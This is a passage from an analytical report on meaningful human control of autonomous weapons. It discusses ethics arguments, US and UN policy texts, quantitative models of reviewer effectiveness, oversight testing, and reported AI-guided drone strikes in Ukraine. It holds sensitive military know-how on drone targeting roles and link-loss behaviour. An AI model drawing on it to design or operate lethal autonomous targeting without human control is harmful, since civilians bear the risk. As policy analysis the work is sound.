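Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have power over life and death because they have neither morality nor mortality. A soldier can recognise an enemy as a fellow human being and may hold fire for a reason that no rule anticipated, but a machine that matches a shape to a profile can't, so the person it kills never had that chance. On this view, the killing is wrong because of how the decision was made, even if machines make fewer errors.

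One reply is that ordinary weapons don't give their victims this chance either. A gun crew firing at coordinates ten kilometres away never sees the people it kills. A defender of the dignity argument can say that someone at least decided to fire at those people and could have refused, but the officer who launched the drone also made a decision and could have refused. The reply is strongest when the officer's decision was specific, because an order to destroy two launchers in one valley tonight is much closer to a decision about particular people than an order to attack any fighter in the province this month.

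Another reply is that the more accurate weapon would spare civilians, and it seems hard to tell them they must run a greater risk so that a human decides whether to kill enemy soldiers. Some defenders of the rule accept this added risk and treat the rule like the ban on torture, which holds even when torture might save lives. Trials could measure the added risk, but they could not settle whether people ought to bear it.

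The accountability argument concerns the mistakes that remain. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. If the drone hits a bus, the victims' families may want someone to answer for it. Nobody can punish the software, and the officer may have kept to every limit of a properly certified weapon. Criminal law usually requires intent, knowledge or at least recklessness, so the officer may have committed no crime. Halving the number of such accidents would not give the families of the remaining victims anyone to hold responsible.

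The usual view is that states and people remain responsible because responsibility can't pass to a machine. The GGE on LAWS included this principle in its December draft, along with duties to investigate incidents and to use weapons only under a responsible human chain of command. This settles who is responsible in principle, but a court still needs proof of what a particular officer knew or should have known.

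Attacks by people often leave the same gap. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, and the United States paid $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead, but nobody went to prison. The case shows that institutions can hold people to account for work they did long before an attack, at least when records show who did it. Limits set before launch can create such records. If an officer has to sign for the area, the hours and the information used to set them, investigators can later ask whether the officer should have known about the bus route.

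Early control therefore answers the accountability argument better than the dignity argument, but only if the officer could foresee roughly what the weapon would do. Blaming the officer for an attack that no one could have predicted would be unfair, and would just move the moral crumple zone from the operator to the officer who launched the weapon.

### Three purposes of human control

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini try to join the two approaches by giving human control three purposes. A person should act as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians. Control should also ensure that someone is legally accountable, and it should keep decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property with a moral agent, which a machine is not. Trials can test how well a person serves as a fail-safe, but the other two purposes would remain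 even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would keep strict human control as the default and let states agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. The Phalanx gun is a good candidate for an exception. An incoming missile has no crew, so little is lost morally if the gun destroys it without human approval, and the captain can answer for having put the gun in automatic mode. The captain must still keep friendly aircraft away, since a human acting as a fail-safe will usually be too slow to intervene.

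The drone in the valley does less well. The officer can be accountable for the mission, and a recall order offers some protection against mistakes. But nobody has considered the three people beside the launcher, so the officer's general decision serves the moral purpose only as far as it covers them. Whether someone would approve the mission depends on whether they think a decision about a category is enough or want a decision about these three people.

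Separating the purposes helps an analyst see which of them a proposed limit serves. A timer reduces mistakes without making anyone more accountable. A signed order makes the officer more accountable, but it reduces mistakes only if the officer takes more care because of the signature. Separating the purposes is less helpful when they conflict. Asking for approval might respect the people in an approaching aircraft but lead to the deaths of the crew it is about to attack, and the captain cannot tell from a list of purposes which should take priority.

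### What US policy requires

The United States relies heavily on early control. Its directive on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, and the latest version that the Department of Defense has made public is from January 2023. The directive requires "human judgment over the use of force", which means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Commanders and operators must also use such weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

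The Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed to complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or request more input from the operator. These limits are a useful safeguard against a drone straying outside its intended area, but they don't help if the people inside that area have changed since launch.

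Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before units receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks do not need this approval. If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the department must test it again. These rules are in effect a form of certification, but they do not include Cummings's demand that the weapon perform as well as trained people.

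*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the president's order of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. Its revised targeting doctrine may indicate where its policy is heading. NDTV quotes the doctrine as saying that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also says that relying only on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

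### The UN text of September 2026

The UN experts' final report also allows for control exercised before launch. Accounts by delegates and campaigners show that it is less detailed than the December draft.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", exercised directly or indirectly |
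| Law to uphold | International law, especially humanitarian law | International humanitarian law only |
| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Self-modification | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | No such limit |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The chair removed the paragraph a day before adoption |

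The phrase "directly or indirectly" comes from Italy's description of the agreed text, in a United Nations transcript. It comes closest to answering the chair's question about whether people can exercise control earlier. To remove any doubt, Türkiye's delegate stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, as another United Nations transcript shows. Greece preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

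France's delegate said the missing elements included limits on self-modification, legal reviews of modified systems, the technical characteristics of tests and the practical side of accountability. Early control depends most on these measures. An officer can hardly rely on a certificate if nobody has to review the weapon again after its software changes.

Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening provisions that had wide support. By July, the experts had added references to predictability and reliability, which were later removed, and others to explainability and traceability. None of these were in the December draft. Some governments objected that these were not agreed legal terms, and on 3 September the chair tried to save the paragraph by adding explanations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging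 Technologies* (2026). The removal matters for accountability as well as safety, because an officer can be held responsible only for what was reasonably foreseeable.

The restriction on targets disappeared earlier, by the July draft. The December draft would have confined autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC treats this as limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, though the wording is looser. The ICRC asked the experts to restore the restriction and to add the ban on weapons that target people. In November it was still calling for a treaty with such a ban.

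Delegates differ on how much practical guidance the text still contains. Panama regretted gaps in the guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice. Italy welcomed measures that translate the concepts into concrete terms, and the chair listed measures on control, risk and accountability among the results. Austria complained of important deletions and fundamental last-minute changes by a few delegations, but still considered the text a solid basis for negotiations.

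### What governments want next

The experts had left the next step to the November conference, where seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The conference decides by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked it.

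Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference gave the experts two years to "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations, according to Anews.

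In statements made in September and recorded by the United Nations, governments disagreed about whether to negotiate and whether the result should be binding. Austria and South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate. Switzerland also aimed for a binding instrument but was open to combining binding and political commitments. France could accept negotiations but put more weight on finding a mandate everyone would support. The United Kingdom welcomed the report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, without saying whether the result should be binding. Türkiye rejected the text as a step towards a binding instrument.

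The United States wanted more time, perhaps in specialised subgroups, to work out how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons. China supported the continued development of rules and a mandate acceptable to all. India wanted time for structured discussion and warned against stigmatising new technologies or impeding legitimate research.

Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, but it called human control an important means of ensuring that weapons comply with the law. Austria insists that humans must always remain in control, and it wants common rules because it fears that states will interpret control in many different ways. Russia would let each state choose its own form of control. One army could then limit its drones to two hours in one valley while another let them search a province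 for two months, and both could claim to have kept humans in control.

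## Testing whether the person makes a difference

An army that claims to keep people in control of its weapons can test part of that claim. When designers give a step to a reviewer or overseer, they predict that attacks will turn out better with that person than without. That prediction may be wrong. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns that just including a human in automated decisions is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

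To test the prediction, engineers can give the same cases to the machine alone, to a person alone and to both together. They need cases whose right answers they know, such as vehicles they have parked on a test range. To learn whether the person helps, they have to compare the pair's results with those of the machine alone, because comparing them with those of the person alone shows only whether the machine helps.

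The cases should include rare ones, such as an ambulance beside a launcher, and degraded ones, such as an image from an iced-over camera. Testers should report the results for these cases separately, because an overall average can hide poor performance on them. For example, a reviewer who catches 70 of 100 errors may have caught 68 of 70 in clear images but only 2 of 30 in blurred ones.

### A reviewer and a thousand targets

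Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If the weapon attacked them all, one attack in ten would be a mistake. A careful reviewer catches 70 of the wrong targets but also rejects 90 of the 900 right ones. That leaves 840 approved targets, of which 30 are wrong, so the share of mistaken attacks falls to 3.6 per cent.

If a system proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, a reviewer who indiscriminately rejects 10 per cent of both the right and the wrong ones approves 900, of which 90 are wrong. One attack in ten is still a mistake. The reviewer prevents ten mistaken attacks only by reducing the total number of attacks by 100, and a program that dropped every tenth proposal would do as well. A supervisor who counted only rejections might think that this reviewer was working hard.

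Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their overall tendency to reject, which a rejection rate mixes together. Sensitivity is measured by d′, which researchers also use to study tired watchers. Here it compares the shares of wrong and right targets that a reviewer rejects. The careful reviewer rejects 70% of wrong targets and 10% of right ones, so their d′ is z(0.7) − z(0.1), or about 1.8. The indiscriminate reviewer rejects both at the same rate and has a d′ of zero.

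The other is the decision threshold, or how much doubt a reviewer needs before rejecting a target. A reviewer with a low threshold rejects more wrong targets but also more correct ones. The table shows three thresholds for reviewers who all have a sensitivity of 1.8.

| Threshold | Wrong targets rejected | Right targets rejected | Mistaken attacks | Best if a mistaken attack is this many times as bad as a lost target |
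|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 10 of 640 | 18 |
| Medium | 70 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 30 of 840 | 4.5 |
| High | 50 of 100 | 32 of 900 | 50 of 918 | 1.8 |

The last column comes from a formula for the best threshold, β:

β = (right targets ÷ wrong targets) × (cost of losing a right target ÷ cost of attacking a wrong one)

A reviewer should reject a target if what they see is more than β times as likely to come from a wrong target as from a right one. If there are nine right targets for every wrong one, and a mistaken attack is counted as 18 times as bad as losing a right target, β is 9 ÷ 18, or 0.5. The reviewer should then reject some targets that look more like right ones than wrong ones.

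A commander can change the threshold with an order to be more careful. In the table, moving from the medium to the low threshold prevents 20 mistaken attacks but loses 180 right targets. To reduce both kinds of error, the army has to raise sensitivity, perhaps with a better picture or more training. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the same theory to people who oversee AI. They call oversight effective only if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system.

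### The person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use information theory to measure how far an outcome depends on the person. Their example is a weapon that labels each object it detects and leaves the decision to attack to an operator. The operator's share is:

share = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the outcome, either an attack or no attack. Y is the machine's label, either "target" or "not a target". H(Z) is the entropy of Z, which is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, before anyone knows the label. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once the label is known. In the model only the operator can cause this remaining uncertainty. If an attack has probability p, the uncertainty is:

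H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Suppose that the machine labels half the objects "target" and the operator always follows the label. Before the label appears, an attack is as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once it appears, no uncertainty remains, so the operator's share is zero. If the operator overrules one in ten of the "target" labels and one in ten of the others, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the share is 47 per cent. If the operator ignores the labels, the share is 100 per cent.

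An operator with a share of 47 per cent has changed only a tenth of the outcomes, so these percentages are easy to misread. An operator who decided by tossing a coin would have a share of 100 per cent but improve nothing, so the share means little without a measure of accuracy. The calculation must also include objects that the machine did not propose. In the example of the thousand targets, every label is "target", so knowing the label removes no uncertainty, and even the indiscriminate reviewer would get a share of 100 per cent.

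For their imaginary weapon, Douer and Meyer assume that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is and has information that the machine does not. One might rely on a camera image, for example, and the other on radio signals. The operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and is close to zero if the machine is three times as sensitive. The share rises again if the operator and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, because the operator then has reason to distrust the machine's threshold.

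Douer and Meyer conclude that simple demands for a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". That follows if the person is meant to influence most outcomes, but a fail-safe matters only in rare cases, and the share is an average. An overseer who overruled one label in 1,000 would have a share of about 1 per cent, even if that one decision saved a school bus. The model also gives approval and veto roles the same share, because it leaves out time and the possibility that an operator fails to answer.

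### Ninety students as factory inspectors

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students and then on another 30. The students played factory inspectors who had to decide from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green signal showed how a machine had classified the item. In the first experiment, the researchers varied the overlap in lengths and the signal's accuracy in four combinations.

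| Best sensitivity possible for the person alone | Machine alone | Both together | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 47% | 60% |

Across both experiments, the predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This overstates how accurate the predictions were, because it rests on six averages, and predictions can correlate well with results even when some are far off. The largest error was for students who had a hard task and a good machine. Their predicted share was 12 per cent, but their measured share was 46 per cent. A similar group in the second experiment had a measured share of 43 per cent.

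Those students overrated their own ability. With the machine's help they reached a sensitivity of 2.0, but they would have reached 2.3 by always following its signal. Their larger share made the results worse, so a designer should not treat a large human share as proof of a good allocation. The pair did better than either could alone only when person and machine were equally sensitive. But the researchers did not test the students without a machine, so the figures for the person alone show what the task allowed rather than what the students achieved.

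*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) traces the performance of a person with AI help to how much the AI adds to what the person already knows and how well the person uses it. By the same reasoning, a second camera angle or a call to a nearby patrol might improve the accuracy of a review more than a second reviewer who sees the same image would.

### A small share and full blame

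*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor signals that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button to flush the tank with cleaning fluid. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports a full tank as empty. Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels. Walking over to check an empty one costs about 750 shekels in lost production.

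The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Even when the operator remembers the tank as full, it is full in only about two cases in 1,000. The cheapest policy is therefore to obey every alert, so the operator's share is zero. The researchers then asked five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined a tank of milk. The control-room operator among them thought that operator bore little responsibility for the loss, while the shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held the operator fully responsible.

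Five answers from one factory are weak evidence about managers in general, but they look much like a moral crumple zone. The supervisor did have a point, though, because in the case the employees read, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier and the operator could have called to ask. The researchers' calculation includes a 15-minute walk but no phone call. By their figures, a call that settled the matter would have been worth up to about 11 shekels whenever the operator had doubts.

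The best policy also depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a needless check. In the factory, a mistake is about seven times as bad. If it were more than about 440 times as bad, the operator should check whenever in doubt, even with the same reliable sensor. Killing a family by mistake could easily be that much worse than delaying an attack by 15 minutes.

The model covers only causal responsibility, the difference that a person's actions make to the outcome. It does not cover role responsibility, which means the duties that an organisation assigns to someone, or legal and moral responsibility. Treating the causal share as a measure of guilt would reward officers for negligence. An officer who approves every proposal without looking has a causal share of zero, but if one proposal is to attack a column of refugees, a court could still ask why the officer did not look.

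An average also can't show what happened in one attack. For single events, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures. The first compares how much the person's own observations and the machine's information each contributed to what the person should have believed. The second rates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew at the time. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably score low on the first, since they saw mainly an icon. They might score fairly high on the second if they had good reason to trust the icon, but neither measure assesses the people who trained them to trust it.

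### Eight measures of an allocation

Accuracy and causal share do not show why an allocation works badly. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* (2014) gives measures for eight issues. Analysts can take these measures from computer models, realistic simulations with people or real operations. The paper demonstrates them on a simulated airliner descent. The table applies them to the operator who approves attacks for six drones.

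| Issue | What testers could record |
|---|---|
| Workload | How busy the operator is, and the longest queue of requests |
| Stability of the work | How often a request comes without warning |
| Responsibility and authority | Steps that a drone performs but the operator answers for |
| Coherence | How often a drone's action disturbs the operator's, as when it turns the camera during a check |
| Interruptions | Checks that the operator breaks off for a new request and never finishes |
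| Limits of the automation | Time that the software spends in conditions it cannot handle, and whether the operator notices |
| Room to adapt | Whether the operator can change the order of work when it gets busy |
| Mission performance | Launchers destroyed, launchers that escaped and mistaken attacks |

Improving one measure may worsen another. If the drones hold their requests and send them in batches, they interrupt the operator less often but create longer queues. If they approve the clearest targets themselves, the operator has less to do but is still responsible for attacks that nobody reviewed. A designer can't tell from the measures which of these effects matters more.

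Commanders will care most about mission performance, but it can look good by luck. In a short trial with few hard cases, an overloaded operator may make no mistakes. Testers could still detect the overload from a long queue or a dozen unfinished checks.

### Trials with planted errors

Checking that a human role exists is much easier than checking that it works. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare the two approaches for the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act exempts military systems, but armed forces face the same choice. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the system has a stop button and the overseer has been trained. A tester would have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they notice its errors, step in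 when they should and override it correctly.

Such a trial needs errors for the reviewer to catch, and a good system may make too few. Testers can plant errors in a simulator, where nobody can mistake a real attack for an exercise. They need to plant many. If a reviewer catches seven of ten planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60 and 79 per cent.

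The errors must also be rare, because people find errors more easily when they are frequent. If testers plant one error in every 200 proposals and each check takes a minute, they need 20,000 proposals, or about 42 eight-hour shifts, to include 100 errors. At one error in 10,000, they would need more than 2,000 shifts. Most testers will have to plant errors more often than they occur in service, and should expect reviewers to catch a larger share of them in the test than they would in service.

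In a crossover trial each person works both with and without the machine, so differences in skill between people affect the result less. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites one in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The trial attributed 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help to automation bias, which counting correct answers alone would not have shown.

Testers can also introduce human failures on purpose. Dickerson and colleagues cite proposals to assess how well new reactor designs withstand failures by their operators. For a weapon, testers could tell the operator to answer late, press the wrong button or leave the console for two minutes, then record what the weapon does.

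In a 2021 briefing for the Pentagon's evaluators, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues wrote that human-machine teams "have never undergone test and evaluation". They meant teams in which people and machines interact extensively, not every crew that operates a machine. Armies have long run exercises with systems such as Patriot. Those exercises exposed Patriot's trouble telling friend from foe, but the problem had still not been fixed by 2003.

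### After an update or a new use

A person's contribution can change even if the person does nothing differently. Suppose engineers improve the software in the example until only 20 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong. They have probably removed the easy errors, so the careful reviewer now catches only five of the 20 but still rejects 10 per cent of the right targets.

| | Before the update | After the update |
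|---|---|---|
| Mistaken attacks without review | 100 | 20 |
| Mistaken attacks with review | 30 | 15 |
| Right targets lost through review | 90 | 98 |

The reviewer lost about 1.3 correct targets for each mistaken attack prevented before the update, and almost 20 after it. The army may still want the review, for legal or moral reasons or because it considers a mistaken attack far worse than a lost target. But a trial of the new software alone would not have shown that the reviewer had become so much less useful.

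A new use can have a similar effect. If the army moves the drones from open desert to the edge of a village, the share of wrong proposals may rise, and they may become harder to spot. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat such tests, and whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger one. Repeating the full trial after every small update would be very expensive. A reasonable compromise might be to run a fixed set of hard cases after each update, and repeat the full trial if the machine's errors have changed in number or kind.

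### From the laboratory to combat

The student inspectors worked in easier conditions than a weapon operator would. Two in five items were defective, so errors never became rare. After each decision, the screen showed whether they had been right. Only 50 decisions counted with each machine, too few for much fatigue, and they lost a point or two for a mistake. An operator in a war may see few errors and get little feedback.

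Recruiting real operators removes only one of these differences. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, had 24 qualified Army aviators perform four sessions of a multitasking test with automation that adapted to their workload, but the task was still artificial. Jamieson and Skraaning report a "frustrating discrepancy" between what models of automation predict and what researchers observe in real life. They add that long-standing methods for allocating functions assume that data on human performance will be available.

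Combat also adds an opponent who can adapt. Testers choose their hard cases in advance, but an enemy who discovers that reviewers overlook launchers under hay will hide more of them there. Fear, noise and lack of sleep probably make reviewers perform worse than they did in the trial. Some may be more careful when lives are at stake, so a trial may overestimate or underestimate how well reviewers perform in combat.

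Trials are better at ruling out a human role than at proving that it will work. If rested operators in a quiet simulator cannot tell wrong targets from right ones, an army has little reason to expect them to do so under fire. Success in the simulator shows only that the role is possible under those conditions, so the army still has to monitor how operators perform in service.

Records from real operations can help, but unlike trial records, they leave out some of the operators' mistakes. Investigators may establish after an attack that the target was a tractor. But when an operator rejects a target and the vehicle drives away, investigators may never find out whether it was a launcher, so they cannot calculate how many valid targets operators have wrongly rejected.

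## Two worked analyses: an attack drone and software that proposes targets

The first system is a drone that searches an area with a camera and can finish an attack after losing its radio link. The second is software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets for people to approve. Armed forces have used both kinds in recent wars, but Anews notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

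### Two functions for the same drone

Jamming often cuts a drone's link to its pilot before the drone reaches its target, so Ukraine and Russia both use drones that can keep flying the attack without that link. Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quotes a Ukrainian pilot who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said the strike would have been impossible without the onboard guidance.

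"Finish the attack if the link fails" is an incomplete description of the drone's function because it leaves out who chooses the target. A person might mark one lorry for the drone to follow, or choose a square on the map and a profile, such as "military lorries", and have the drone attack one that it finds there. The same drone may be able to do both, but on the chair's reading of the UN experts' text, it would probably count as an autonomous weapon only on the second mission.

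Most of the reporting from Ukraine describes drones that follow a target a soldier has marked. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls this function "target lock". A soldier identifies and marks the target, and the software keeps following it for the last seconds of flight even if the video or command link fails, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. OSINTukraine (2025), citing the German newspaper Bild, describes videos of the operator's view from another Ukrainian unit. The software draws green boxes around possible targets and purple ones around targets it has already recognised, and a box turns red once the operator has approved the attack with the cursor.

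Ukraine's defence ministry has also described a drone closer to the profile. The operator flies it to a designated grid square, where its onboard systems search for military equipment, put a tracking marker on a target when they recognise one, and steer the drone into its final dive, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). Yet the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* says that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike". Both statements can be true if sending the drone to a grid square counts as the decision to strike, or if the operator still confirms the target, which would require a working link at that moment.

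Fully autonomous drones seem to have been rare. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* argued in June 2025 that AI had not yet transformed the battlefield. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI-enabled systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. But the use of AI guidance is growing fast. The defence ministry says successful strikes with it have increased tenfold since the beginning of the year.

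Hunder's pilot describes a feature that blurs the line between following a target and choosing one. The guidance system has a memory of things like cars and motorcycles, and if the pilot places the marker during the approach, the drone adjusts to the car. This helps when there is one car, but if there are two, the software may pick between them. The software may also end up choosing if a marked lorry disappears behind smoke and the drone then looks for a lorry again. An analyst therefore has to ask what the drone does when it loses its target, because a drone that searches for a replacement has switched from following to choosing without anyone deciding that it should.

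### When the operator can still see and intervene

An operator who marks a target needs to recognise it before the link fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator can tell an army lorry from a farmer's at 600 metres, that the link usually fails at 200 metres, and that the drone flies at 25 metres a second. That leaves 16 seconds to recognise the lorry, check its surroundings and mark it. After the link fails, the drone flies for another eight seconds, during which nobody can intervene.

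If jamming cuts the link at 700 metres, the operator never gets a clear view, but the software may still offer a box to approve. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda quoted someone praising AI that detects a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it when "you may not even see" it yourself. This helps in finding targets, but an operator who approves the box at that distance has left the identification to the software. Waiting for a better view would let the operator take part in the identification, at the risk of losing the link first. Much of the human role in such a drone is choosing whether to approve early or wait, and a designer who allows approval at any distance leaves that choice to an operator under pressure.

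The time without a person also determines how out of date the operator's decision can get. In eight seconds, a bus travelling at 15 metres a second covers 120 metres, so the operator should look at least that far along the road before marking the lorry. If civilians arrive as often as in the earlier valley example, the chance that a group arrives in those eight seconds is about 1 in 4,500. A drone that also attacks without a link, but first searches a grid square alone for an hour, acts on much older information, and the chance rises to nearly 1 in 10.

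Attention is a smaller problem for an operator who flies one drone at a time, because the demanding part is short, but it becomes a problem when one person controls several. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes, and perhaps to let one person control many systems at once. If two drones reach their 16-second windows together, the operator can judge only one target properly, and the other drone should then have no permission to attack. An average such as the fan-out could hide this conflict.

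The table sets out the human roles that follow from this, using the invented figures.

| Step | Human role | Time | Attention | Information | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Commander sets the area, hours and kinds of target | Hours | Ordinary staff work | Recent images, civilian traffic, positions of friendly troops | The information starts to age at once |
| Search | Operator watches the video while software suggests targets | Minutes | One drone at a time near a target | The whole picture as well as the boxes | People may overlook whatever has no box |
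| Choose a marked target | Operator approves one vehicle | 16 seconds | Undivided | A clear view of the vehicle and its surroundings, and the state of the link | Decoys, and haste as the link weakens |
| Follow the marked target without a link | None | Eight seconds with nobody watching | None possible | Only what the operator saw before | The drone may switch vehicles, or someone may walk up |
| Choose by profile without a link | None after the link fails | Up to an hour with nobody watching | None possible | Only what people knew when the link failed | Mistaken, captured or surrendering targets, and civilians who have arrived |
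| Assess | Another crew inspects the site | Minutes to hours | Separate from the next attack | The operator's last image and new pictures | Nobody may know what the drone saw at the end |

### What happened when nobody could intervene

Two cases show how the profile is used, though the evidence for both is incomplete. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said in June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested ten fully autonomous drones against Russian soldiers two years earlier. The drones flew to the front line near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched for and attacked people, buildings and vehicles. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The unit that launched the drones could neither watch nor stop them,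 according to OKO.press' Polish article *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest*.

Afterwards, people flew ordinary drones over the area and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry. They concluded that the autonomous drones had hit them, although no video shows it. Kokhanovskyy did not attend the test, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. The article also points out that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, which makes it hard to check whether an attack was lawful. The people who launched these drones had to guess from the wreckage what the drones had attacked, so nobody would have found out if a wounded man had been trying to surrender.

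Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, and Kokhanovskyy said this ban was why Ukraine had not used the technology on a large scale. According to Glavcom, he also said that officials were discussing with defence companies whether to relax the ban.

The other case is a Russian drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men in their forties, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators directed the drone to the petrol station and that its software then selected a target on the final stretch. Its developers had reportedly trained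 the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching a tank. The specialists inferred that it was autonomous partly because other drones of this kind had no antennas for remote control. They also found pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack.

If this account is right, the three died because the software failed to steer the drone round a building, not because it mistook them for something else. People had already made a more basic mistake by sending the drone to a petrol station in a city. Even if the station was a military objective, the expected harm to civilians might have ruled out an attack. An approval role would have given someone a last look at the people nearby, but it's hard to say whether someone who had already chosen such a place would have called the attack off.

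### The role for the drone's operator

An approval role is workable for a marked target. The operator should approve only a vehicle that they recognise themselves, after checking the area around it. The drone may then finish the attack without its link, provided that it keeps following the same vehicle and breaks off if it loses track of it. If the link fails before the operator has marked a target, the drone should not attack. The drone should also send back and store the picture on which the operator based the decision, so that investigators have evidence beyond the damage at the site.

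This rule lets some targets escape, and an army under heavy jamming will object that it loses them just where it most needs the drones. Losing a target is serious when it is a launcher about to fire at a town. Usually, as with Harpy, the army can try again, and soldiers can lose fewer targets by first using another drone to identify a particular vehicle.

For the profile use, the human role should be called activation. A commander can still decide the area, the hours, the number of attacks and the kind of target. But the commander should use the drone this way only against objects that are military by nature, for a short time, and in a place that someone has just checked for civilians and friendly troops. The edge of a village would not meet these conditions. The 2024 test would not either, because its profile included people and buildings of any kind and nobody could call the drones back.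 An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* adds that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself may go wrong on the way and threaten friendly forces or civilians, so the check has to cover the route as well as the target area.

The recommendation for a marked target depends on the drone staying with the vehicle the operator marked. If trials showed that it sometimes switched to another vehicle after losing its link, the army should treat it as a drone that chooses targets by profile, and apply the same limits, even though an operator had marked the first vehicle.

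Tr

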